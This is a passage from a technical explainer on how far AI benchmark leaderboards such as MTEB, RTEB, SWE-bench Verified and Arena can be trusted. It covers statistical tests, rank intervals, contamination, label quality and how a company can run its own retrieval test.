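| gemini-embedding-001 over SFR-Embedding-Mistral | about 0.002 | 0.05/44 = 0.00114 | Not significant, so stop |
| Four others | 0.02 to 0.05 | | Not tested |

The one surviving difference, between the two Voyage models, is only 1.2 points, while Gemini's lead over SFR-Embedding-Mistral is 3.0 points. The Voyage models come from the same company and do well on much the same tasks. Voyage-context-4 is ahead on at least 18 of the 22 tasks, usually by a little, so its lead is very consistent. Gemini's larger lead varies more from task to task.

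The comparisons to count in *K* depend on the question. A developer who decided in advance to compare a new model with its predecessor has one comparison and needs no correction. A reader who picks out the most striking gap in a table has in effect looked at all the pairs and should correct for all of them. Correcting for more pairs makes real differences harder to detect, so it is better to name the important comparisons before seeing the results.

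### Rank intervals at two levels

In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) use these tests to give each model a range of ranks. They first work on one task at a time. For each model, they run a paired test against every other model and apply Holm's correction. The model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. If two of ten models are significantly better than model A and five are significantly worse, A's interval is 3 to 5.

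The second level combines the tasks to predict a model's rank on a new one. Neuhof and Benjamini sort the model's best possible ranks across the tasks in one list and its worst possible ranks in another, then cut off some of the extremes at each end. With *N* tasks and an allowed error of α, they take the value at position (*N* + 1) × α/2 in the first list, rounded down, and the value at position (*N* + 1) × (1 − α/2) in the second, rounded up. With 51 tasks and α = 0.5, those are the 13th and 39th values.

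Adding test items narrows the interval for a model's rank on a single task, but adding tasks does not necessarily narrow the interval for its rank on a new task. If a model ranks second on some datasets and twentieth on others, testing it on a thousand datasets will not remove that variation.

#### Results on TabArena and MMLU

TabArena compares methods for making predictions from tables of data. Neuhof and Benjamini calculated rank intervals from its results for 44 models on 51 datasets. The leaderboard's Elo ratings placed one version of k-nearest neighbours, a simple method that predicts from similar past examples, above five other models. The rank intervals put every version of k-nearest neighbours at the bottom, because the method repeatedly ranked among the worst on individual datasets.

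Two of the top models, CatBoost and the neural network RealMLP, had identical intervals for a new dataset, but their intervals differed on individual datasets. RealMLP's were narrower than CatBoost's where the answer is a number and wider where it is one of several labels. On a dataset about airline customers, RealMLP's interval was 1 rank wide and CatBoost's was 6. All the TabArena intervals rely on paired tests of scores from repeated, overlapping splits of the same data, and this overlap tends to make such tests overconfident.

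On MMLU, the general knowledge test, they compared 15 language models and treated each of the 57 subjects as a separate task. They averaged each model's answers over 100 wordings of the prompt, so that no single wording could decide its score. In high school macroeconomics, the models fell into clear groups. In abstract algebra, nearly all the intervals overlapped, so the order of the models in that subject means very little.

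They then built the intervals from 47 subjects and checked them on the other ten. Coverage was at least 45% for every model, as the theory guarantees for the settings they chose. This is a weak guarantee, because it allows a model's rank on a new subject to fall outside its interval more than half the time. Coverage of 90% would require much wider intervals.

The guarantee also applies to each model separately. It does not hold if someone picks the leader and reads only its interval, because picking the leader favours models whose scores were raised by chance.

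#### Why the bootstrap fails when models tie

Neuhof and Benjamini tested both ways of making intervals for a single task on simulated data, where they knew the true ranks. The table shows how often the intervals contained those ranks, averaged over settings with a target between 90% and 98%:

| Method | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.984 | 0.661 |
| Paired tests with Holm's correction | 0.999 | 0.984 |

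The failure comes from the head start described above. If ten models are equally good, any order among them is equally correct, so each model's interval should run from 1 to 10. But the model that happened to score highest has a head start in every redraw, so it rarely comes last and its interval stops short of 10.

Coverage gets worse as the number of models grows. With a target of 95% and uncorrelated models, it was between 71% and 77% for ten models and about 57% for thirty. With thirty models, using 200 observations instead of 10 barely improved it. Near-ties, which are common at the top of leaderboards, should also lower coverage. The rank intervals for Stekel's six leading models come from an ordinary bootstrap, so they may well be too narrow.

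### How much luck inflates the winner's score

Drawing fewer tasks each time reduces the leader's advantage, because chance then has more influence on each redrawn ranking. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems and results for 173 models, drawing 268 problems at a time. Agent benchmarks often call each problem a task, but it corresponds to a test item in MTEB.

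They also used the draws to estimate how much of the winning score was luck. In each draw, they took the top-scoring model and subtracted its score on all 500 problems from its score in the draw. They averaged this difference over 5,000 draws and multiplied the average by √(268/500) = 0.73, because luck affects scores more when there are fewer problems.

Two models tied for first place with 79.2%, but this score was inflated by an estimated 0.9 points, which puts their true level nearer 78.3%. The two leaders ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed model ranked first in 26.4%. Both leaders had 80% rank intervals of 1 to 6, and 13 models shared the top tier.

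The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than the 0.9-point inflation. Those seven new leaders may still have been better than the ones they replaced, since the old leaders' scores were probably inflated too, but the increases alone are weak evidence that they were better.

Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and 12 of the benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues chose the leader on half the problems and scored it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The smaller draws don't fully solve the problem of ties, because drawing 268 of 500 problems shrinks the leader's advantage by only about a quarter.

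The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of problems, so cutting it from 0.9 points to 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified would take about nine times as many problems, or 4,500. Each entry's score would then be more accurate, but it would still measure a model combined with a harness.

### Why more problems don't always help

An agent's score depends on the model, the harness, the problems and how these combine. On UnityBench-Mini3D, Kimi K3 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in two third-party harnesses (66.2% to 62.3% and 62.0% to 61.3%), but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher when each model ran in its own developer's harness (72.5% to 66.4%). Testing on more problems would give a more precise estimate of each gap, but it would not settle which model is better.

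Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separated these effects on nine agent benchmarks. Their main data cover 54 models, 13 harnesses (which they call scaffolds) and almost 30,000 attempts. They split the variation in results into parts:

- *V*ₘ is the variation between models that persists across harnesses and problems.
- *V*ₘₚ comes from models being better at different problems.
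- *V*ₘₕ comes from models suiting different harnesses.
- *V*ₑ is everything left over, including luck in a single attempt.

With *p* problems and *h* harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark is

reliability = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₘₚ/*p* + *V*ₘₕ/*h* + *V*ₑ/(*p* × *h*)).

A reliability of 1 means all the differences between the models' average scores are lasting. A harness that helps every model equally has no effect on reliability, since it doesn't change the models' order.

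Adding problems shrinks only the terms divided by *p*. Suppose the first three parts are each 1 and the leftover part is 3.3:

| Problems | Harnesses | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.76 |

The first and last rows need the same number of attempts per model. Spreading those attempts over more harnesses helps far more than adding any number of problems could.

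Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. The reliability of ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding unlimited similar problems would have raised it by at most 0.097. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 problems, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. The same benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and harness with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994. A company choosing a finished agent can therefore trust these rankings more than a researcher comparing the underlying models can.

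They also estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the order of the same models. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These figures are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so its harnesses might agree moderately well or hardly at all.

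Using a wider range of benchmarks also helps show which model is the better agent in general. Spreading the same total number of problems over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running everything cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 problems from each benchmark would cost about $8,100 and give a projected reliability of 0.71.

To check their estimates of the models' abilities, Hardy and colleagues compared them with rankings on four other agent benchmarks. The estimates had an average Kendall correlation of 0.79 with those rankings, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of the nine benchmark scores. Three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

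### How few votes can change the order

On a leaderboard built from votes, the models don't all answer the same prompts, so a paired test on shared items is impossible. Neuhof and Benjamini instead tested the gaps between Bradley–Terry ratings, using a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes. They included 45 models with more than 2,000 contests each.

Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 44 points and was alone in first place. The next six models had rank intervals running from 2 to 7 or 8. About half of the models' intervals matched those Arena publishes, and most of the others were wider.

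These intervals show what could happen if chance had produced a different set of votes. A separate question is how few votes someone would have to remove, choosing them deliberately, to make two models change places. As a rough answer, removing one win from a model with *n* votes against evenly matched opponents lowers its share of wins by about 0.5/*n*, and its rating by about 347/*n* points. Erasing a lead of *g* points therefore takes about

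*g* × *n* / 347 votes.

Suppose each model has 10,000 votes. OpenAI's o3 was in second place, 1.3 points ahead of ChatGPT-4o, and removing about 39 of its wins, or 0.4% of its votes, would erase that lead. Erasing Gemini's 44-point lead would require removing roughly 1,300 votes, or 13%. Someone who chose upset wins could remove fewer, because removing a win that had a predicted chance of only 10% lowers the rating 1.8 times as much as removing a win in an even contest.

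Even a statistically solid lead can depend on a small share of the votes. With 10,000 votes, a lead of twice a rating's standard error is about 7 points, and removing 200 of the leading model's wins (2% of the votes) would erase it. With 40,000 votes, a lead of two standard errors would depend on only 1% of them. This does not mean the lead is due to chance, because removing votes at random would take away both wins and defeats, and their effects would mostly cancel out.

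Careless or dishonest votes can affect the ranking. Adding a fake win raises a rating by about as much as removing a real one lowers it, so 39 fake votes for ChatGPT-4o could have put it level with o3. Both models have the same rank interval, 2 to 7, so the change would mislead only readers who rely on exact ranks.

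## Judging what a high rank says about capability

A model can lead a benchmark by more than chance would explain and still be no better than its rivals at other work. It may have trained on the benchmark's data, or some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong. Resampling the tasks can't reveal either problem, because every sample comes from the same benchmark.

### Contamination and the zero-shot score

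Contamination occurs when a model is trained on benchmark data or data very like it. In the worst case, the training data includes the test questions and their answers. The usual case in MTEB is milder. Many datasets have a public training part and a separate test part, and a developer can train only on the training part. The model then learns what kind of text the dataset contains and what its annotators counted as relevant. This improves its performance on that dataset, but a customer's documents may look quite different.

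MTEB's zero-shot score shows how much of this a developer has reported. *Maintaining MTEB* defines it as

*z* = 1 − *n*_train / *n*_total,

where *n*_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark and *n*_train is the number the model trained on. The model e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a score of 95% on MTEB(eng, v2). With 41 tasks, that corresponds to training on two of them, since 1 − 2/41 = 0.951. A footnote in Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) describes the score the other way round, as the share of datasets the developer did train on, but under the formula a higher score means less overlap.

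The zero-shot score depends on how many benchmark datasets a model trained on, not on how much the training helped. A model trained only on the summarization dataset would have a zero-shot score of 97.6%, although that dataset makes up a seventh of its Mean (TaskType). The score also does not count artificial examples that a developer wrote to resemble a benchmark dataset.

The score also depends on developers reporting their own training data, which outsiders can't check for a closed model. When MTEB first used the score as a filter, the leaderboard showed only models that scored 100% and models whose training data were unknown. The filter would have hidden E5-mistral because its developers disclosed two datasets that lowered its score, while a model whose developer disclosed nothing stayed listed. Users complained that the filter penalized honesty, and the maintainers dropped it.

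In January 2025, Enevoldsen (2025), one of the maintainers, also warned that with a strict default, visitors who couldn't find the models they were looking for would switch to the unfiltered table. He leaned towards keeping every model visible and adding a column of warning symbols. According to Futurum Group, the site rebuilt in 2026 still shows whether a model was trained on benchmark data.

*Maintaining MTEB* also plots average performance against the zero-shot score for the older English benchmark, and concludes that the highest-ranked models owe their scores to training on the benchmark's tasks. The plot alone can't prove this, because a developer who collects more training data of every kind will probably get both a better model and a lower zero-shot score. But when two models are within a point of each other, the one whose training data overlaps less with the benchmark is the safer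 choice for unfamiliar data.

### RTEB's private datasets

RTEB, the retrieval benchmark that joined the MTEB site in October 2025, keeps some of its data private to reduce contamination. At launch it listed 20 open datasets and 13 private ones, from fields such as law, finance, healthcare and code. MTEB's maintainers run the private tests themselves. For each private dataset they publish a description, some statistics and a few sample queries with their documents.

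A model that does much worse on the private datasets than on the open ones may have overfitted to public data. Hugging Face reported at launch that some models showed a notable drop, but its text gives no figures.

A model can also drop on the private datasets because of the languages they use. Seven of the 13 private datasets are in German, French or Japanese, while only four of the 20 open ones are non-English or multilingual. An English-only model would therefore drop even if it had never seen any of the open datasets. A reader who commented on the announcement noticed that English-only models tended to do worse on the private data and multilingual ones better.

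Private datasets can also contain previously published material. One of the finance datasets comes from TAT-QA, a public collection of questions about financial reports. Another draws partly on FiQA, which is also the source of one of MTEB's public retrieval tasks. A model's training data could therefore include the original text even if nobody leaked the private version.

#### Who can see the private data

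The main objection to private datasets is that some developers may have more access to them than others. The maintainers have pledged not to publish models trained on the data and to test on it only through public channels, but outsiders have to trust them to do so. One of the announcement's authors is listed on Hugging Face as a member of both the RTEB organization and Voyage AI, which sells embedding models that compete on these leaderboards. This isn't evidence that Voyage misused the data, but competitors without such a connection have reason to ask who can access it.

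Commercial models raise a second problem. To test one through its API, the maintainers have to send the private texts to the company's servers.

*LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that closed benchmarks make it harder for the research community to audit results or to see why a score changed. They also let developers test many versions privately and publish the best one.

The private results no longer count towards the ranking. According to a notice on MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page, the maintainers have "temporarily removed" the private column. In the accompanying code change, MTEB calculates the Borda rank from the public tasks alone and replaces Mean (Task), previously the average of the public and private means, with the public mean. If the change was in force on 30 November 2026, Oldridge's state-of-the-art claim for Nvidia's models on RTEB rests on data that anyone can download.

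### How many tasks a cheat would need

Since nobody can rule out contamination, it helps to know how much of it would change a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues used real benchmark scores to calculate how many tasks each model's developer would have to train on to put it first. The table shows this number for the median model on two collections of language-model tests, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU.

| Aggregation rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
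|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 (92%) | 44.5 (78%) |
| Arithmetic mean | 13 (54%) | 16 (28%) |
| Median score | 12 (50%) | 23 (40%) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 (50%) | 29 (51%) |

Under pairwise majority, the winner has to match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks.

A rough calculation explains the gap between the first two rules. Suppose a middling model scores 50 on every task, the leader averages 75, and training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100. Each perfect score is 25 points above the leader's average and each remaining score is 25 points below it, so the developer can draw level by training on half of the tasks. Now suppose the same model beats 50% of its rivals on every task and the leader beats 95%. A perfect score raises the model's win rate on a task to 100%, which is only five points above the leader's average because the leader is already close to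 the maximum. The developer therefore needs perfect scores on 90% of the tasks to draw level.

The result also applies to Borda count, which gives the same order as mean win rate when no models tie. It therefore supports MTEB's choice of Borda count, although Gordienko and colleagues did not test MTEB. Stanford's HELM, by contrast, switched from win rates to mean scores for ranking models in its 2025 version, HELM Capabilities, partly because win rates depend on which models are in the pool.

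Three assumptions lie behind the numbers:

- Training on a task gives the model a perfect score on it.
- The model's scores on all other tasks stay the same.
- The other models do not change.

The first assumption makes cheating look easier than it is, since leaked data may improve a score only partly. The second could make cheating look either easier or harder than it is. Gordienko and colleagues point out that training on a few tasks can damage a model's performance elsewhere, but it could also help on similar tasks, so the developer would need to train on fewer tasks.

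The medians also describe typical models, while the developers with the most to gain already have models near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 22 of the 4,507 models could reach first place under mean win rate by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with about 44 under the arithmetic mean. On the multilingual MTEB in October 2025, Qwen3-Embedding-8B was 209 Borda votes behind the leader. It would have taken first place by moving up 21 places on each of ten of the 131 tasks.

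### Comparing models with people

An uncontaminated score can still be a poor guide to capability if the answer key is unreliable. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) checked this by comparing people with embedding models on the same tasks, using small samples from 16 MTEB datasets in 26 combinations of dataset and language. People averaged 77.6. Three of the 13 models did better, and the best, jasper_en_vision_language_v1, averaged 80.1.

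That average hides a sharp division by language, which appears when the published results are split into English and everything else:

| | English (16 combinations) | Arabic, Danish, Norwegian and Russian (10) | All 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| jasper_en_vision_language_v1 | 88.6 | 66.7 | 80.1 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 83.8 | 69.3 | 78.2 |
| People | 77.0 | 78.7 | 77.6 |

Jasper scored more than 11 points above people in English and 12 points below them in the other languages. E5-mistral, the best of the 13 models outside English, still trailed people by more than nine points. With equal numbers of English and non-English combinations, people would have ranked above every model.

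The human scores are rough, partly because each sample had only 20 to 50 items. The annotators were men aged 20 to 35 who worked in language processing and were co-authors of the paper. Two of them did each English task, but only one did each task in another language. They had no special training for the tasks, so specialists might do better. The study covers reranking but not full retrieval, because nobody can read thousands of documents for every query.

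#### Datasets on which people disagree

The English results look less impressive for the models once the labels come under scrutiny. El Assadi and colleagues recommend replacing three of the datasets:

- **Emotion classification.** The two annotators chose the same label about half the time. One text reads, "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous", and the annotator has to pick a single emotion for it. People matched the official label on only 45.8% of the texts.
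- **Clustering of arXiv papers.** The annotators' groupings agreed no better than random ones would have. A paper on learning from video and sound could belong with computer vision, audio processing or machine learning, but the answer key accepts only one of them.
- **Similarity of Russian news articles.** Faults in how the dataset's creators extracted the text left some of it garbled.

When informed people can't agree on the answer, a model that scores well has probably learned the labelers' habits. El Assadi and colleagues found that models tended to beat people by the widest margins on the datasets where people agreed least. In one example, they compare a human score of 45.8 on the emotion dataset with 87.1 for the best model, but their results table gives 87.1 as jasper's average over four English classification datasets, so the gap on emotion alone may be different.

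Leaving out the three datasets would raise the human average from 77.6 to 81.0. Some of that rise is automatic, since people did badly on all three. El Assadi and colleagues also propose showing human agreement beside each dataset's scores, which would be fairer. In reranking, the annotators largely agreed on which texts were relevant, so a model's lead there probably reflects a real skill.

Datasets can also have accurate labels and still differ from real use. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) criticizes BEIR, an older collection of retrieval tasks, because several of its datasets were not originally search tests. In some, the "relevant document" is just the exact answer to a question. MTEB also reuses existing datasets, and about half of RTEB's come from question-answering collections. Hugging Face warns that questions in such collections often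 share words with the passages that answer them, which favours models that rely on matching keywords.

### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

The best-known case of a leaderboard losing its value comes from coding. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems described earlier, gives a model a bug report or change request from a real project and runs the project's own tests on the model's solution. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. On 23 February 2026, the company announced that it no longer measured what the strongest coding models could do. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, lists the three reasons OpenAI gave:

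- Some tests were too narrow. They rejected correct solutions that differed from the original in an unstated detail, such as the name of a helper function.
- Some tests were too wide. They checked for behaviour that the task description never mentioned.
- The problems and their solutions were public, so a model might have seen the answer in training.

Flawed tests and contamination reinforce each other. A model can't infer an unstated function name from the task description, but it can reproduce the name if the original solution was in its training data. A flawed test can therefore favour a contaminated model over a better one.

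OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice five months later. In July 2026 it audited the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, with five software engineers reviewing each suspicious task, and found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score on the same tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With 30% of the tasks broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It might have recalled the original solution, guessed what the tests checked for or submitted a wrong answer that passed. OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate the ranking without the broken ones.

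Two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, showed similar signs in a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which Ganhotra cites. Models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Common problems may also be easier, so memorization may not explain the whole gap. RTEB's open datasets include both benchmarks as retrieval tasks.

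Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The operator would publish what reviewers checked and removed, the tests' unstated requirements, what it did to limit leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be most useful to someone comparing models, because it would show whether the order changes when the doubtful tasks are removed.

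### When the order survives

Ranks can still be useful despite these faults. Faults that raise every model's score by a similar amount don't change the order, and there is good evidence that models often keep their order even when their scores change.

Models' ranks on the old and new English MTEB, for example, have a correlation of 0.90. If scores are roughly normally distributed, about 86% of model pairs would keep the same order in both versions. Among the top tenth of models, the correlation would fall to about 0.65 under the formula given earlier. The two versions also share many datasets, which guarantees some agreement. The result shows that the old ranking did not depend heavily on the removed tasks, but a company's own documents could differ from both versions in ways that the versions do not differ from each other.

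The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied the general question of when rankings carry over. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and the article describes his research into why they drove progress despite their flaws.

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs. When Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset of the same size from very different images and retrained well-known model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, though their accuracy differed.

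All the models in those experiments trained on the same data, unlike the models on language and embedding leaderboards. Hardt's later work suggests that this difference matters a great deal. Developers can prepare a model for a type of test without using any test questions, for instance by adding many multiple-choice questions to its training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and argue that differences in such training can make one family of models look better than another. To correct for this, they fine-tune each model on the same relevant data before the test. In follow-up work with Guanhua Zhang, Hardt and Dominguez-Olmedo found that rankings from different benchmarks agreed much better after this step.

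MTEB tests models as their developers submit them, so its ranks reflect both a model's underlying quality and its preparation for the tests. Someone who will use the model unchanged benefits from that preparation if it also helps on their own task. Someone who plans to fine-tune the model on company data should care more about how models compare after equal training, which the leaderboard doesn't show.

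### Results on data the models had not seen

The most direct way to check whether a high rank reflects capability is to compare models' results on public tasks with their results on tasks that no outsider could have seen. Published checks of this kind mostly concern language models and agents, and their findings conflict.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of problems that combine several kinds of thinking, has public and private parts. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two parts correlated at about 0.97. The typical difference between a model's two estimates was smaller than its margin of error, and no model stood out as unusually good on the public part.

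*MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use outside software tools, found larger differences. Most models scored higher on its 500 public tasks than on its 500 private ones, by up to 9.6 points.

| Developer | Average lead of public over private tasks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.4 points |
| Google | 5.2 |
| Anthropic | 4.8 |
| Open-source models | 3.8 |

The gap between public and private scores differed between models, whereas a public half that was simply easier would raise every model's score and might not change their order. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.8 points higher on the private half, so switching from public to private tasks would gain it 10.4 points on the OpenAI model with the largest gap. The paper treats such gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination, because it compares few models and the groups are uneven in size.

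A third approach works for benchmarks that never had private questions. Researchers write new questions that match the public ones on measured properties such as difficulty, then test models whose training ended before the new questions appeared. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of 20 models in which some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on their new "twins". The method has so far been validated only for question answering.

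For embedding models, the closest published comparisons change the language, as Stekel's Portuguese leaderboard does, or the labels. The table converts that leaderboard's correlation with the multilingual MTEB, and the two correlations above, into the approximate share of model pairs that keep their order, assuming normally distributed scores. Chance would give 50%.

| Comparison | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
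|---|---|---|
| *GIM*, public and private parts | 0.97 | 92% |
| Old and new English MTEB | 0.90 | 86% |
| Multilingual MTEB and Stekel's Portuguese benchmark | 0.75 | 78% |

Agreement was highest where the two sets of tasks were most alike. A private dataset built the same way as the public one tests for contamination, but it doesn't test whether the ranking holds for other kinds of tasks.

Most MTEB retrieval datasets mark a document as either relevant or not, so a full explanation and a passing mention can count the same. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), ZeroEntropy, which sells search models, had three language models regrade documents from 28 MTEB datasets on a scale from 0 to 10, then ranked 16 embedding models by the new grades. Its own model, zembed-1, rose from eighth to first, while the small harrier-0.6b fell from second to eleventh.

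ZeroEntropy had an interest in that result, and it attributes the rise of models like its own to training on graded relevance. Its model led voyage-4 by only 0.715 to 0.712. The comparison also changed more than the labels, because the new average includes reranking and instruction retrieval, while the old ranks come from MTEB's retrieval column alone. Even so, a fall of nine places suggests that a high retrieval rank can depend on how the benchmark defines relevance.

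Evidence from real products is much harder to find because companies rarely publish their search logs or internal test results. As a result, nobody can reliably quantify how well an MTEB rank predicts success with a given company's documents.

### From a shortlist to a test of one's own

Tom Aarsen, one of RTEB's creators, also recommends private testing. When a reader told him that a private benchmark on one's own task was the best predictor, he agreed but noted that not everyone has the data, and he advised those who can to "use your own tests" (InfoQ, *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models*).

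For a company choosing a search model, such a test could go as follows:

1. **Make a shortlist from the column for the relevant task type**, in the right language. Exclude models that are too large, too expensive or not licensed for the purpose. Take about five of those that remain, including some whose rank intervals overlap with the leader's, and add BM25 as a simple baseline. Given Lee's results, a language model may deserve a place as well if the searches need a lot of reasoning.

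2. **Collect real queries**, ideally a few hundred from the search logs. Keep the spelling mistakes and odd phrasing. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) alters the queries in MTEB's retrieval datasets but leaves the documents alone, because in practice users' requests vary more than the documents they search. The same trick can stretch a small set of queries, though reworded copies don't count as independent ones.

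3. **Label the results.** For each query, pool the top ten documents from every candidate, remove the models' names and have someone who knows the subject grade each document. Pooling matters because a model would otherwise get no credit for a good document that only it had found. A second person should grade part of the pool. If the two often disagree, the instructions need work before the scores can mean much.

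4. **Run each model as the product would run it**, with the right prefixes and vector length. Long documents usually need splitting into passages, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) treats the size and method of splitting as a possible influence on retrieval quality in its own right. All candidates should get the same passages unless the product would split them differently for each model.

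5. **Compare the models query by query**, with the paired test described earlier.

6. **Check the winner on fresh queries.** Choosing the best of five favours a lucky model, so it is worth setting aside half of the queries until there is a winner and a runner-up to compare.

The number of queries determines how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose the difference between two models' nDCG@10 scores on a single query has a standard deviation of 20 points:

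| Queries | Standard error of the lead | Smallest lead that counts as significant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

RTEB requires at least 50 queries per dataset, which is enough for an average over many datasets but too few for a company testing on only one. Even 400 queries may not show which of two models is better if they are a point apart on the leaderboard. In that case, the company can choose the cheaper or faster model, since its users are unlikely to notice the difference.

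The metric should also fit the product. Many search systems use an embedding model to find 100 candidates, then a slower reranking model to put them in order. The reranker can correct a poor order, but it can't recover a document that the embedding model missed. For such a system, the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first 100 results is a better measure of the embedding model than nDCG@10. The model with the highest retrieval score on MTEB may not do best on that measure.
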